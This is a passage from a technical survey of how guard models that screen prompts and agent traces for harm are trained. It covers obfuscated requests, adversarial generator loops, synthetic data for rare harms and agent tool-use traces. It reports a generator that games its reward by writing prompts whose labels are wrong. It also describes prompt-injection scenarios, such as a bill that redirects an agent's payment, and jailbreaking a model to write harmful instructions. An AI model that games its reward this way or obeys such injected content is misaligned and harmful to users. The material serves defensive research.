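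Small details of the training data can matter too. In an earlier version, the program that imitated typing on the wrong keyboard treated a few letters differently in training than in testing, and the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered this way. After the developers fixed this mismatch and rebalanced the altered examples, the model missed 12.5%. They made both changes before retesting, so fixing the mismatch may explain only part of the improvement.

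The developers also tried six rounds of additional data and one change to the training objective. When the model caught more obfuscated harm, it also tended to flag more obfuscated harmless text, and when it flagged less harmless text, it tended to miss more harm. All the experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the limit may be the model's size rather than the data. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 89% on the altered requests, compared with 85% for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests but missed slightly more harmful ones.

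An alternative is to restore the spelling before the guard model reads the text. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data already included altered text. Six kinds of alteration still lowered its average score from 49.6% to 40.5%. A program that replaces lookalike letters, closes up spaced-out words and changes numbers back to letters recovered 6.9 of the 9 points without retraining. However, the developers chose both the alterations and the repairs, so an attacker who invents a new alteration would probably benefit more from the program's failure to cover it than from the program's mistakes.

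### Feeding errors back into training

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a guard model learns to recognise them. Some developers therefore use a loop in which a language model or a red team generates new examples, the guard model classifies them, and the developers add the ones it gets wrong to its training data and retrain it. The generator can also learn from the results to produce more examples that cause errors.

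*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop to build DuoGuard, a 0.5-billion-parameter guard model. The team started with about two million labelled examples in English, French, Spanish and German. For each example, a generator wrote eight new versions that were supposed to keep the original label. The team added only the misclassified versions to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. They also trained the generator to prefer versions the classifier had misclassified over those it had classified correctly.

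In theory, the two models play a game over the quantity

E[−log p(y | x)] − β · KL(generator ‖ original generator)

Here x is a generated text, y is the label of the example it came from, and p is the probability the classifier gives to that label. The classifier is trained to minimise the quantity and the generator to maximise it. The KL term measures how far the generator has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets the penalty for moving. Deng and colleagues prove that for a suitable β, alternating updates converge to an equilibrium in which neither model can do better by changing alone. The result depends on y still being the correct label for the generated text.

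DuoGuard averaged an F1 of 74.9% on six English tests, compared with 63.4% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts, accounts for 7.2 points of the 11.5-point difference, and Llama Guard 3 did better on XSTest and OpenAI's moderation test. A larger model trained on the same generated data scored 76.2%, so the examples were also useful for training a model other than the one that had misclassified them.

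It's less clear how much of the improvement came from searching for errors. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the synthetic data from the first round, and the largest gains in that round were in Spanish and German, so ordinary synthetic text in those languages might also have helped. The ablations compare successive rounds but don't include an equal amount of randomly chosen synthetic text.

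### When the generator cheats

The generator can also earn its reward by writing prompts that don't match their labels. If the developers ask for a harmless prompt and the generator writes a harmful one, a classifier that correctly flags it appears to have made a mistake. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in an experiment at Apple.

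They first trained a classifier with 300 million parameters on three public datasets and measured its loss on every example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling errors, and fine-tuned a generator on the remaining examples with above-average loss. The generator wrote 10,000 new examples for the classifier to train on. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for text on which the classifier had a high loss. The table shows results on ToxicChat in per cent. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

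| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Plus text from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| With one round of reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| With two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 69.4 |

On ToxicChat, fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier's ranking of messages but lowered F1 by 11 points, which suggests that the usual threshold no longer suited the classifier's scores. Resetting it might have recovered some of the loss. F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points on three other tests. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, both measures on ToxicChat were lower than before any generated text was added. Ilin and colleagues inspected the generator's output and found harmful text labeled "safe" and harmless text labeled "unsafe". They conclude that the gains level off after one iteration.

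A loop therefore needs an independent check on labels. In the process SecWest describes, agents attack the live classifier, and only verified misses go into retraining, along with legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked. A new version replaces the old one only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set limit. *Fence* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the synthetic text can pass for real data. This keeps the generator's output close to realistic traffic, but a realistic example can still have the wrong label.

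### Do the gains extend to new attacks?

Akhi's classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the training prompts held out for testing. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the test contained three types of attack absent from training. The classifier caught every attack of the types it had seen but only 18% of the encoded attacks. Training on a quarter of the data gave 76.2%, so more examples of the same types didn't help. Akhi also tried two smaller versions of the model, and accuracy didn't rise consistently with size.

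The gains extended further within a type of attack. After training on the 24 encoded and split attacks, the classifier caught every attack that used different introductory phrases, encodings and ways of splitting. This suggests that a few varied examples can teach a classifier to recognize a whole type, if developers already know the type exists. On a public test of human-written injections, the project's original classifier caught only 22%, while a detector from the company deepset, trained on the other part of the same dataset, caught 98%.

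JavelinGuard's broader mixture has 120,021 examples, 75,250 of them safe. JavelinGuard's strongest version missed 3.4% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the other prompts. On BIPIA, a test of instructions hidden in outside content, it missed nine of 67 attacks and wrongly flagged 13 of 58 harmless items. Datta and Rajasekar compare model designs trained on this mixture. They don't test the effect of removing any source, so their results don't show which attacks or red-team examples were responsible for these results. They also drew training data from garak, a tool for attacking language models, and used garak's attacks as one of their tests.

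New attacks don't always defeat a detector. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false positives. All four families shared the narrow goal of extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions, so the detector could learn features of that goal from the three it was trained on. Akhi's withheld attacks also shared their goals with the training data, but their encoding hid the words a small classifier could have used to recognise them.

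## Can synthetic data stand in for rare harms?

Examples of rare harms, such as threats against an ethnic group, are hard to collect because a random sample of real traffic contains almost none. People have to read thousands of ordinary messages to find each one. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so developers can't collect and label them in the ordinary way. For harms expressed in text, many developers have a language model write the missing examples.

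### The older remedy: searching real traffic

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system used active learning, in which the current classifier picks the messages that people label next. Markov and colleagues included messages that the classifier rated as likely harmful or was unsure about, along with some chosen at random. The random messages matter because a classifier gives low scores to harms it hasn't learned, so searching by score alone would keep missing them.

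To test the method, the team trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they had it score 500,000 real messages, used the scores to choose about 2,000 to label, and retrained it with those messages added. About 40% of the messages chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

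| Label | Share found at random | Share found by active learning | Messages to label per example, random | Messages to label per example, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3,333 | 149 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1,111 | 54 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 417 | 41 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 400 | 23 |

If these shares cover all three rounds, random sampling found about two hateful threats and active learning found about 40. The exact multiple for that label is therefore uncertain, but every label gained at least tenfold.

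Active learning needs a stream of real messages and a classifier that already recognises some of the harm, and a new product has neither. Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so they used GPT-3 to write the first examples.

### How developers make synthetic examples

Generating synthetic data usually starts with a written policy. Nandwana and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model Roblox's rules and had it write prompts that might lead a chatbot to break them. They generated new prompts because, they argue, reusing those in public datasets limits variety.

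Language models used to generate synthetic data can refuse to write harmful examples. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the bank Capital One for enlarging small datasets of harmful text. In early experiments, safety-trained models such as Llama 3 were less effective at writing malicious text, so the researchers chose a Mixtral model instead. Synthetic data from a model that tends to refuse is likely to have the fewest examples in the most severe categories, where real examples are also scarcest.

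A generator that doesn't refuse to write harmful examples may still write them all in one style. To vary the style, Markov and colleagues filled a template with random details, such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. They also banned the phrase "self-harm" from the self-harm examples, so the classifier couldn't learn to rely on it.

For a guard model that checks responses, the next step is to have chatbots answer the prompts. Nandwana and colleagues used three, including a Qwen model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The chatbots broke the rules at very different rates:

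| Chatbot that wrote the answers | Violations | Harmless answers | Odds of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24,172 | 29,668 | 0.8 |
| Mistral | 44,262 | 15,720 | 2.8 |
| Qwen, refusals removed | 46,042 | 13,967 | 3.3 |

Generating answers with several chatbots adds variety, but it also makes writing style a clue to the label. Judging by style alone, the odds that an answer is a violation are four times as high for the Qwen model's style as for the Llama model's. Developers could remove this clue by making violations the same share of each chatbot's answers.

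Another language model then labels the answers. Nandwana and colleagues used two open-weight judges, with GPT-4o as the reference for label quality. Against human experts' labels, GPT-4o caught 90.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of harmless answers. Suppose a judge with these error rates reads 1,000 answers, half of which are violations. It would label about 499 as violations and be wrong about 9% of them. If the chatbot mostly refuses and only 50 answers are violations, the judge would label about 134 as violations and be wrong about two-thirds of them. A judge's violation labels are therefore least reliable for harms that are hard to elicit, which are often the harms developers need synthetic data for.

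Skipping the judge is riskier still. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled by hand. They gave each example the label implied by the instructions or sample texts in its prompt, without checking what GPT-3 had written. Adding this data made the classifier worse. They suspect the wrong labels did more damage because the team already had a large, clean dataset, whereas earlier studies that found a benefit had started with almost no labels.

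Filtering removes some of the errors. One method Markov and colleagues used for their training data also works on synthetic text. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Where the model's score conflicted with the label, they marked the example as suspect. They then checked a random portion of the suspect examples, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, they had all the suspect examples labelled again.

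Developers also remove near-duplicates, because a generator that gets similar instructions thousands of times repeats itself. Copies give one phrasing too much weight, and a copy of a training example in the test set makes the guard model look better than it is. Rad and colleagues converted texts into embeddings and skipped any text that was too similar to one they had already picked. Comparing only texts with the same label, as SingGuard-NSFA's developers did, keeps hard-negative pairs intact.

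Even clean, varied and correctly labelled text can differ from what users write. Markov and colleagues found that the text in their real traffic was usually much longer than the text in public datasets. Their classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. Synthetic text can teach similar false clues, and a test set from the same generator would not reveal them.

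### Roblox Guard 1.0 with and without synthetic data

Nandwana and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic data by retraining Roblox Guard 1.0 with the same settings but no synthetic data. The original training set included 173,831 synthetic exchanges, 45% of its examples. The rest came from the public datasets Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails.

They trained two other variants. One had no written explanations, which the full mixture attaches to about two-thirds of the examples. The other used a single fixed template instead of "input inversion", a technique that varies the order in which the model has to give its explanation, verdict and category. The table gives F1 in per cent.

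| Test | Full model | Without synthetic data | Without explanations | Without varied order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 1.0, prompts | 91.9 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 87.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | 70.3 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTest, prompts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 79.1 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 89.5 | 84.9 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
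| XSTest, prompts | 86.4 | 77.1 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 86.0 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 87.3 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| HarmBench, responses | 85.7 | no valid output | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 69.9 | 64.5 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| WildGuard, responses | 80.6 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| Roblox's own test, responses | 79.6 | 20.3 | 82.3 | 80.7 |

Without the synthetic data, F1 on Roblox's own test fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. People wrote the prompts for that test, so a shared generator style can't explain the gap. But the synthetic examples were also the only part of the mixture based on Roblox's rules, and the variant without them did about as badly as guard models trained on other lists of rules, such as WildGuard, which scored 15%. Synthetic examples can therefore teach a platform's own rules quite well, but the team didn't train a variant on real violations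 from Roblox, so we can't tell whether real examples would work better or worse.

The test may also not be fully independent. Nandwana and colleagues calibrated the judges on what they call a holdout dataset. GPT-4o's published recall, false positive rate and F1 on that dataset are exactly what it would get by catching 806 of the 892 violations in Roblox's test set and wrongly flagging 185 of the 1,980 harmless items. The team may therefore have tuned the judges, and through them the training labels, on the test set. In the comparison of finished guard models, GPT-4o scored only 66.3% on Roblox's test, against 85.6% as a judge. If the two datasets are the same, different instructions probably explain the gap.

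On the public tests, losses were small where the related training data stayed in the mixture, at 2 points on BeaverTails and about the same on Aegis. WildGuard's responses were an exception, with a loss of 12 points. The largest loss on a public test was 21 points, on OpenAI's moderation set.

Factors other than the missing content could also have caused this. The team didn't replace the synthetic examples, so the variant trained on 45% less data. The share of positives also fell from 56% to 47%, which could have made the model less likely to flag anything. The variant couldn't produce valid verdicts on HarmBench, so some of its errors elsewhere may also have been problems with the output format. Replacing the synthetic examples with the same number of public ones, at the same share of positives, would have separated these causes.

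The other two ablations had much smaller effects than removing the synthetic data, which lowered average F1 by 10.4 points over the 12 tests with a valid score. Removing the explanations lowered it by 1.1 points over all 13 tests, and keeping the order fixed lowered it by 0.8. Explanations helped most on responses from Aegis 2.0 (4.4 points) and HarmBench (3.9 points), but the model scored 2.7 points higher on Roblox's own test without them. Nandwana and colleagues suggest that this test contains more straightforward violations, which a model can catch by matching simple patterns. The varied order helped most on XSTest (3.0 points). The team reports one score per variant, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

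### Synthetic data compared with real traffic

Markov and colleagues came closer to comparing synthetic with real examples. They trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second with 69,000 synthetic examples added, and a third that also had 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's own traffic. The table gives AUPR on a separate sample of that traffic, as a percentage averaged over three runs.

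| Label | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41.7 | 55.1 | 84.3 |
| Hateful threats | 39.3 | 57.0 | 85.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 59.2 | 77.9 | 91.1 |
| Self-harm | 6.3 | 8.6 | 62.1 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 16.5 | 9.3 | 44.3 |

Real traffic greatly improved the classifier on every label. Synthetic data helped with hate and with sexual content involving minors, hardly helped with self-harm, and made the classifier worse at detecting graphic violence. The test favours the real messages because both come from the same traffic, but the classifier also had to moderate that traffic.

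Part of the explanation may be how much synthetic text each label received, which the team don't report. For hate, they used templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filled with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket. The sentence is hateful with a group and harmless with an object, so the classifier had to learn that neither the insult nor the name of a group makes a sentence hateful on its own. GPT-3's writing was also much weaker than that of current models, so the gain for self-harm may be larger today.

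The team also found a use for real messages that nobody had labelled. They added a small network, called a critic, that tries to tell public text from real traffic by looking at the classifier's internal representations. They then trained the classifier to make the two kinds of text hard to tell apart:

total loss = classification loss + 0.01 × (difference between the critic's average scores for public and real text)

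With public data and 100,000 unlabelled messages, AUPR on self-harm rose from 6.3% to 28.1%, far more than with the synthetic examples, and AUPR on graphic violence rose from 16.5% to 45.3%. Most of the advantage disappeared once labelled traffic was available. A developer who has real messages but can't afford to label them may therefore gain more from this method than from generating text.

OpenAI has continued to use both real and synthetic data. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a repeating loop of anonymised real data, active learning, expert labels and "targeted synthetic data generation". This document and the 2022 paper both report results on a public test set and link to the same release. On that set, AUPR rose from 61% to 82% for graphic violence and from 76% to 87% for sexual content involving minors, but fell slightly for hateful threats,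 from 73% to 71%. The newer model also differs in design and accepts images, so its data may not be the main reason for the gains.

### HarmAug: synthetic requests for a smaller model

Synthetic data can also help developers shrink a guard model. *HarmAug* (2024) uses distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's verdicts. In a common form, the larger model gives each text a probability t of being harmful, the small model gives it a probability p, and training minimises

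loss = −t·ln(p) − (1 − t)·ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals t, so the small model learns the larger one's certainty as well as its verdict. No person has to label the text, but distillation needs many harmful requests for the larger model to score. HarmAug jailbroke a language model to overcome its refusals and had it write harmful instructions.

Their small model has 435 million parameters, but its F1 and AUPR were comparable to those of guard models with more than seven billion, and it needed much less computation and memory. It also sped up automated searches for attacks and reduced the computation needed to retrain against new jailbreaks. Synthetic requests can evidently help transfer a larger guard model's abilities to a smaller one, but distillation also trains the smaller model to miss any rare harm that the larger one misses.

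### GRAID: checking what the generator writes

Rad and colleagues started from a small set of real examples and enlarged it in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to reconstruct a text from its category and a single vector, which is the sum of the vectors for the text's tokens. A sum doesn't record word order, so the model produces something similar but not identical. An added penalty keeps the new text close to the original in meaning:

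loss = prediction loss + 3 · Σ wᵢ · ‖t − eᵢ‖

Here t is the vector of the original text and eᵢ is the vector of the i-th token in the new text. The weight wᵢ is larger for tokens whose vectors are closer to t, so a few closely related words are enough to keep the penalty low.

In the second stage, Mixtral rewrites the examples. An embedding model then checks whether each new text differs enough from the original, and a second language model checks whether it still belongs to the same category and follows at least one of the rewriting instructions. If a text fails, the checking model generates an explanation and Mixtral tries again, up to a set number of times.

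The team took 600 examples per category from BeaverTails and from WildGuard's data, then trained two small classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, after each stage. The first stage doubled the data to 1,200 examples per category, and the second doubled it to 2,400. The last column shows results for a training set of the same size whose second-stage text was unfiltered. The scores are F1 in per cent.

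| Dataset and classifier | Real examples only | Plus first stage | Plus both stages | Both stages, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 57 | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 63 | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 68 | 73 | 77 | 76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 65 | 73 | 77 | 73 |

Filtering added 1 to 5 points at the same dataset size. For ModernBERT on BeaverTails, adding unfiltered text doubled the amount of data but gave worse results than stopping after the first stage. These results are good evidence that filtering matters more than the amount of data.

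The gain over real examples is harder to interpret. Both datasets contain many more real examples than the 600 per category, and Rad and colleagues didn't test how much adding those would have helped. The published averages also equal the mean of the scores for four harmful categories, except in the two results for WildGuard's real examples, where they are about 5 points higher than that mean. The averages measure how well the classifiers sort harmful text by type, so they don't show whether the synthetic data caused more false alarms on harmless text.

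The generated text is more varied, which Rad and colleagues present as an advantage, but some of that variety is also drift from the original texts. For BeaverTails, the average sentence grew from 14 words to 26, and the reading level rose from about third grade to ninth grade. The texts that the filter rejected stayed closer to the originals, with 18 words per sentence, probably because the filter requires a minimum difference. A filter like this can push the training data away from short, plainly worded messages, which are common in real chats.

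### Translated examples

A harm that is well covered in English may be rare in the training data for other languages. Only about 5% of the data Markov and colleagues used was non-English, and they hadn't rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. OpenAI reports that its newer model is more accurate than the previous one across 40 languages, but doesn't attribute the improvement to any particular kind of data.

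Machine translation is an easy way to fill the gap, because it turns each labelled English example into a labelled example in every other language. But a translation can lose the slang or double meaning that made a sentence harmful, while the label stays "harmful". SingGuard-NSFA's developers relabelled every translation for this reason. If developers translate mostly one class of example, the language also becomes a clue to the label, as happened with HaloGuard.

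Neither team published a controlled comparison with text written by native speakers. DuoGuard's gains in Spanish and German aren't evidence that plain translation works, because its generator produced new examples. Translation can't supply examples of harms that English speakers don't write about, such as insults aimed at a local minority. For those, developers need native speakers or real traffic in the language.

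### When synthesis is not an option

Some training data is illegal to produce. OpenAI's general moderation model checks for sexual content involving minors only in text. Platforms compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, but this method can't identify new images. Detecting those requires a classifier trained on examples. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five such classifiers are on the market and that the training data is illegal to possess.

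On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier with a model card, a document that describes a model's data, training and measured errors. The card covers data handling, dataset composition and deduplication. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained and tested the model on access-controlled data from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is a US nonprofit that runs the reporting hub for suspected abuse material. The classifier also covers AI-generated images, so generating training examples would mean producing the material it is meant to detect.

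Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from real uploads. OpenAI estimates that the new classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. That would raise precision by a factor of about 1.9 (1/0.52), which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images are about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss. In a partner's test, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another partner found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

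The model card also reports errors by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. The cause is unclear from these figures. The training data may contain too few images from that group, but the racial tags are also estimates, and US racial categories are an imprecise measure of appearance.

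With text, a developer could generate more examples for the group that the classifier serves worst, as Markov and colleagues did to reduce bias in hate detection. Examples of child abuse imagery have to come from organisations that are legally allowed to hold them, and OpenAI depends on such organisations for datasets. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to make different errors. No other developer of these classifiers publishes a model card, so outsiders can't check whether another collection would close the gap.

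## What does a guard model learn from tool-use traces?

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The agent searches the user's inbox, opens the newest bill, which lists a new bank account for payments, and sends the money to that account. The request is ordinary, companies do change banks, and the payment matches the bill. But the search results show that this bill came from a different sender than all the earlier ones, and the agent didn't check the sender.

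None of these messages gives good reason for flagging it on its own, so a guard model has to compare the payment with the bill and the search results. It can learn to do this only from training examples that contain all three. If the agent had instead asked the user to confirm the new account, the trace would be harmless, even though every earlier step would be the same.

### What the label describes

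Developers can label a whole trace, a single step or a single tool call. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, labels whole traces. Each step consists of an action by the agent and whatever came back, and the rule is

trace is unsafe ⇔ at least one step is unsafe

If an attack appears in the trace but the agent ignores or refuses it, the correct label is "safe".

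Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, label single steps. Their guard model protects agents that browse the web. At each step it receives the user's task, the text of the current page and a screenshot, and decides whether the page contains an instruction meant to divert the agent. It doesn't see what the agent does next. By these definitions, and with the separate labels for harm and attacks in *AprielGuard*, the electricity bill would probably get the following labels:

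| What the agent does | *AgentDoG* | *AprielGuard* | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays into the new account | unsafe | harmful, attack | malicious |
| Asks the user to confirm | safe | harmless, attack | malicious |

A developer who pooled these datasets without relabelling them would teach the guard model conflicting answers for the second row.

A verdict on the whole trace can also come too late. The successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), describes a live system that checks the trace just before the agent delivers its final answer, when any payment the agent made has already gone out. The WARD guard model checks the page while the agent is still choosing its next action, so it can stop a payment before it is made.

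*SingGuard-NSFA* covers only risks visible in a single request or response. These include 8 of the 17 threats to agents on a list by OWASP, a software security organisation. *SingGuard-NSFA*'s input format could be extended to check individual tool calls.

When an operator has its own policy, the label also depends on that policy. *ShieldAgent* (2025) argues that a test item for an agent guard needs an instruction, a trace, a policy and a label, and that earlier benchmarks supplied only the instruction. Feng and colleagues label each trace with every rule it breaks. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a guard model both to pick the relevant policy from a library and then to judge the trace.

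### How developers simulate traces

Most of the traces in these training sets are simulated. The process in *AgentDoG* has four steps:

1. Software draws a risk at random, consisting of one of 8 sources (such as a corrupted tool result), one of 14 ways the agent can fail and one of 10 kinds of harm. It also decides whether the agent will notice the risk, and picks tools from a library of about 10,000.
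2. A language model plans the task, the steps and the exact point at which the risk enters.
3. Language models play the user, the agent and the tools. At the planned point, the risk appears, for example in a tool result, and the agent either handles it or carries on.
4. Programs check the format, and a language model helps check that the trace matches its labels. An unsafe trace must show the agent doing something wrong, so an attempted attack isn't enough.

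The team generated over 100,000 traces, and the checks kept about 52% of what the process produced. It drew each part of the risk separately to cover rare combinations, but there are 1,120 possible combinations (8 × 14 × 10), so 100,000 traces would provide an average of fewer than 90 examples of each.

Simulated traces can also reveal the label. At the end of each trace, a language model writes a summary that includes whether the attack succeeded, and according to the published description, this summary is part of the finished trace. If it stays in the guard model's input, the model can get the label from the summary without following the steps.

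Cao and colleagues relied less on simulation. They had a web agent carry out 4,040 harmless tasks on real websites and saved the page at every step. They also built 20 imitation platforms, such as email and social media sites. For each saved page, a language model then wrote one malicious and one harmless text to insert into copies of the page at the same place, such as a pop-up or a comment. A guard model trained on these pairs can't treat every pop-up as an attack. The main dataset has 177,585 examples, 51% of them harmless.

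### Why length and harmless traces matter

A guard model learns little about which step matters from a single label on a long trace. Traces in ATBench, the test built by AgentDoG's developers, average nine turns and, in the newer version, about 4,000 tokens. The decisive evidence may be one line in a tool result. AprielGuard's training therefore includes examples of up to 32,000 tokens.

Splitting a trace into short pieces and checking each one avoids long inputs but multiplies false alarms. If a guard model wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and errors on the pieces are independent, the false positive rate for a trace of n pieces is

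1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At f = 2%, a trace of nine pieces has a false positive rate of about 17%, and one of 50 pieces about 64%. In a real example, *AprielGuard* tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which reads at most 512 tokens, by cutting longer inputs into overlapping windows and using the highest score. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 17% of harmless items on public attack tests and 71% on agent workflows. Seven independent windows at 17% each would produce a similar rate (73%), though harmless workflows may also look more like attacks.

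Training data also needs more than one kind of harmless trace. In AgentDoG's safe traces, the agent notices a planted risk and deals with it. These traces are good hard negatives because they contain the same attacks as the unsafe ones. But a guard model could learn from them that a trace is safe when the agent refuses or warns. Ordinary use usually involves no attack and nothing to refuse, so developers also need traces in which an agent simply books a flight or edits a file.

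### AprielGuard: results on agent workflows

AprielGuard's developers tested it on 4,326 simulated workflows that they built themselves. The attacks target parts of a workflow such as the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and memory, tool parameters and messages between agents. The table shows results without written explanations, in per cent.

| Guard model | Harm: recall | Harm: F1 | Attacks: recall | Attacks: F1 |
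|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 77 | 86 | 91 | 95 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 | 36 | 18 | 30 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 28 | 43 | 21 | 34 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 84 | 73 | 81 | 80 |

Granite Guardian 3.3 is the most informative comparison. On public tests of attacks in ordinary text, its F1 was 87%, compared with 93% for AprielGuard. On workflows, its F1 fell to 34%, while AprielGuard's rose to 95%. A guard model can therefore recognise attacks in prompts well and still miss most of them in workflows, which suggests that AprielGuard learned something useful from its traces.

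Flagging every workflow in this test would give an F1 of 74% for harm and 84% for attacks, because 59% of the workflows are harmful and 73% contain attacks. Every competing guard model in the comparison scored below this baseline. The smaller Granite model came closest, but it wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless workflows. AprielGuard clearly beat the baseline and wrongly flagged only about 1% of the workflows without an attack.

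AprielGuard's developers wrote both the test and the training data, so some of its lead may come from training on workflows simulated in the same way as those in the test. Only 142 of the test workflows contain harm without an attack, so the test measures little about agents that make harmful mistakes on their own. None of the published experiments removes the traces from training. AprielGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, its other data and its list of attacks, any of which could explain part of its lead.

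A second in-house test has 282 long documents and conversations, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, with harmful or manipulative text inserted at different depths. AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful items and 98% of the attacks, but wrongly flagged 11% of the items without an attack. Long inputs apparently aren't the model's main difficulty. It may have more trouble distinguishing instructions meant for the agent from instructions that merely appear in a report.

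### AgentDoG before and after training

*AgentDoG* and *AgentDoG 1.5* come closer to isolating the effect of traces, because they report scores for the same models before and after training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Other researchers created R-Judge, a test of agent traces. ATBench had 500 traces when the team tested AgentDoG and 1,000 when they tested AgentDoG 1.5, so its scores are comparable only within each group.

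| Guard model | Starting model | R-Judge: before | R-Judge: after | ATBench: before | ATBench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | Qwen3, 4 billion | 68.4 | 91.8 | 61.6 | 92.8 |
| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68.4 | 91.7 | 59.4 | 87.4 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.7 | 78.2 | 49.6 | 87.6 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 33.7 | 75.7 | 48.6 | 60.3 |
| | Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 54.1 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 69.0 |
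| | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 81.0 | 92.2 | 45.9 | 72.4 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.7 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 70.9 |

Every model improved on both tests, and the gains on R-Judge can't come from the training and test data sharing a generator. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice in giving a verdict. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored 34% on R-Judge, well below chance, which suggests that many of its answers weren't valid verdicts. Llama 3.1 initially flagged almost every trace.

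Large general models do well without this training. Gemini 3 Flash was 95% accurate on R-Judge, ahead of all the AgentDoG models. So traces may mainly teach a small model to do what a large one can already do from instructions. Guard models trained on chat do much worse. On the first version of ATBench, Llama Guard 3 caught 7% of the unsafe traces and Qwen3Guard 11%, with no false alarms. *AgentDoG* attributes this to training on single prompts and short conversations, which leads these models to overlook unsafe steps in the middle of a trace.

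The newer ATBench exposes a weakness in the first AgentDoG. The four-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 93% on the first version, which came from the same simulation process as its training data but used different tools. Its accuracy was 64% on the second version, for which the developers had expanded the scenarios and tightened the checks. The published precision and recall imply that its false positive rate rose from 10% to 61%. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 76% on both versions, so the second isn't harder for every model. SingGuard-NSFA's false positive rate also rose sharply on text from outside its own pipeline.

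### How 1,000 traces can replace many more

AgentDoG 1.5 used only about 1,000 training examples. Its developers generated a larger pool, had GPT-5.4 write an explanation for each trace, and selected the examples most likely to improve the verdicts. The selection uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the model's weights would change its loss. For a set of target traces q, the team wrote one answer that identifies the risk and one that misses it, and combined the gradients into a single direction:

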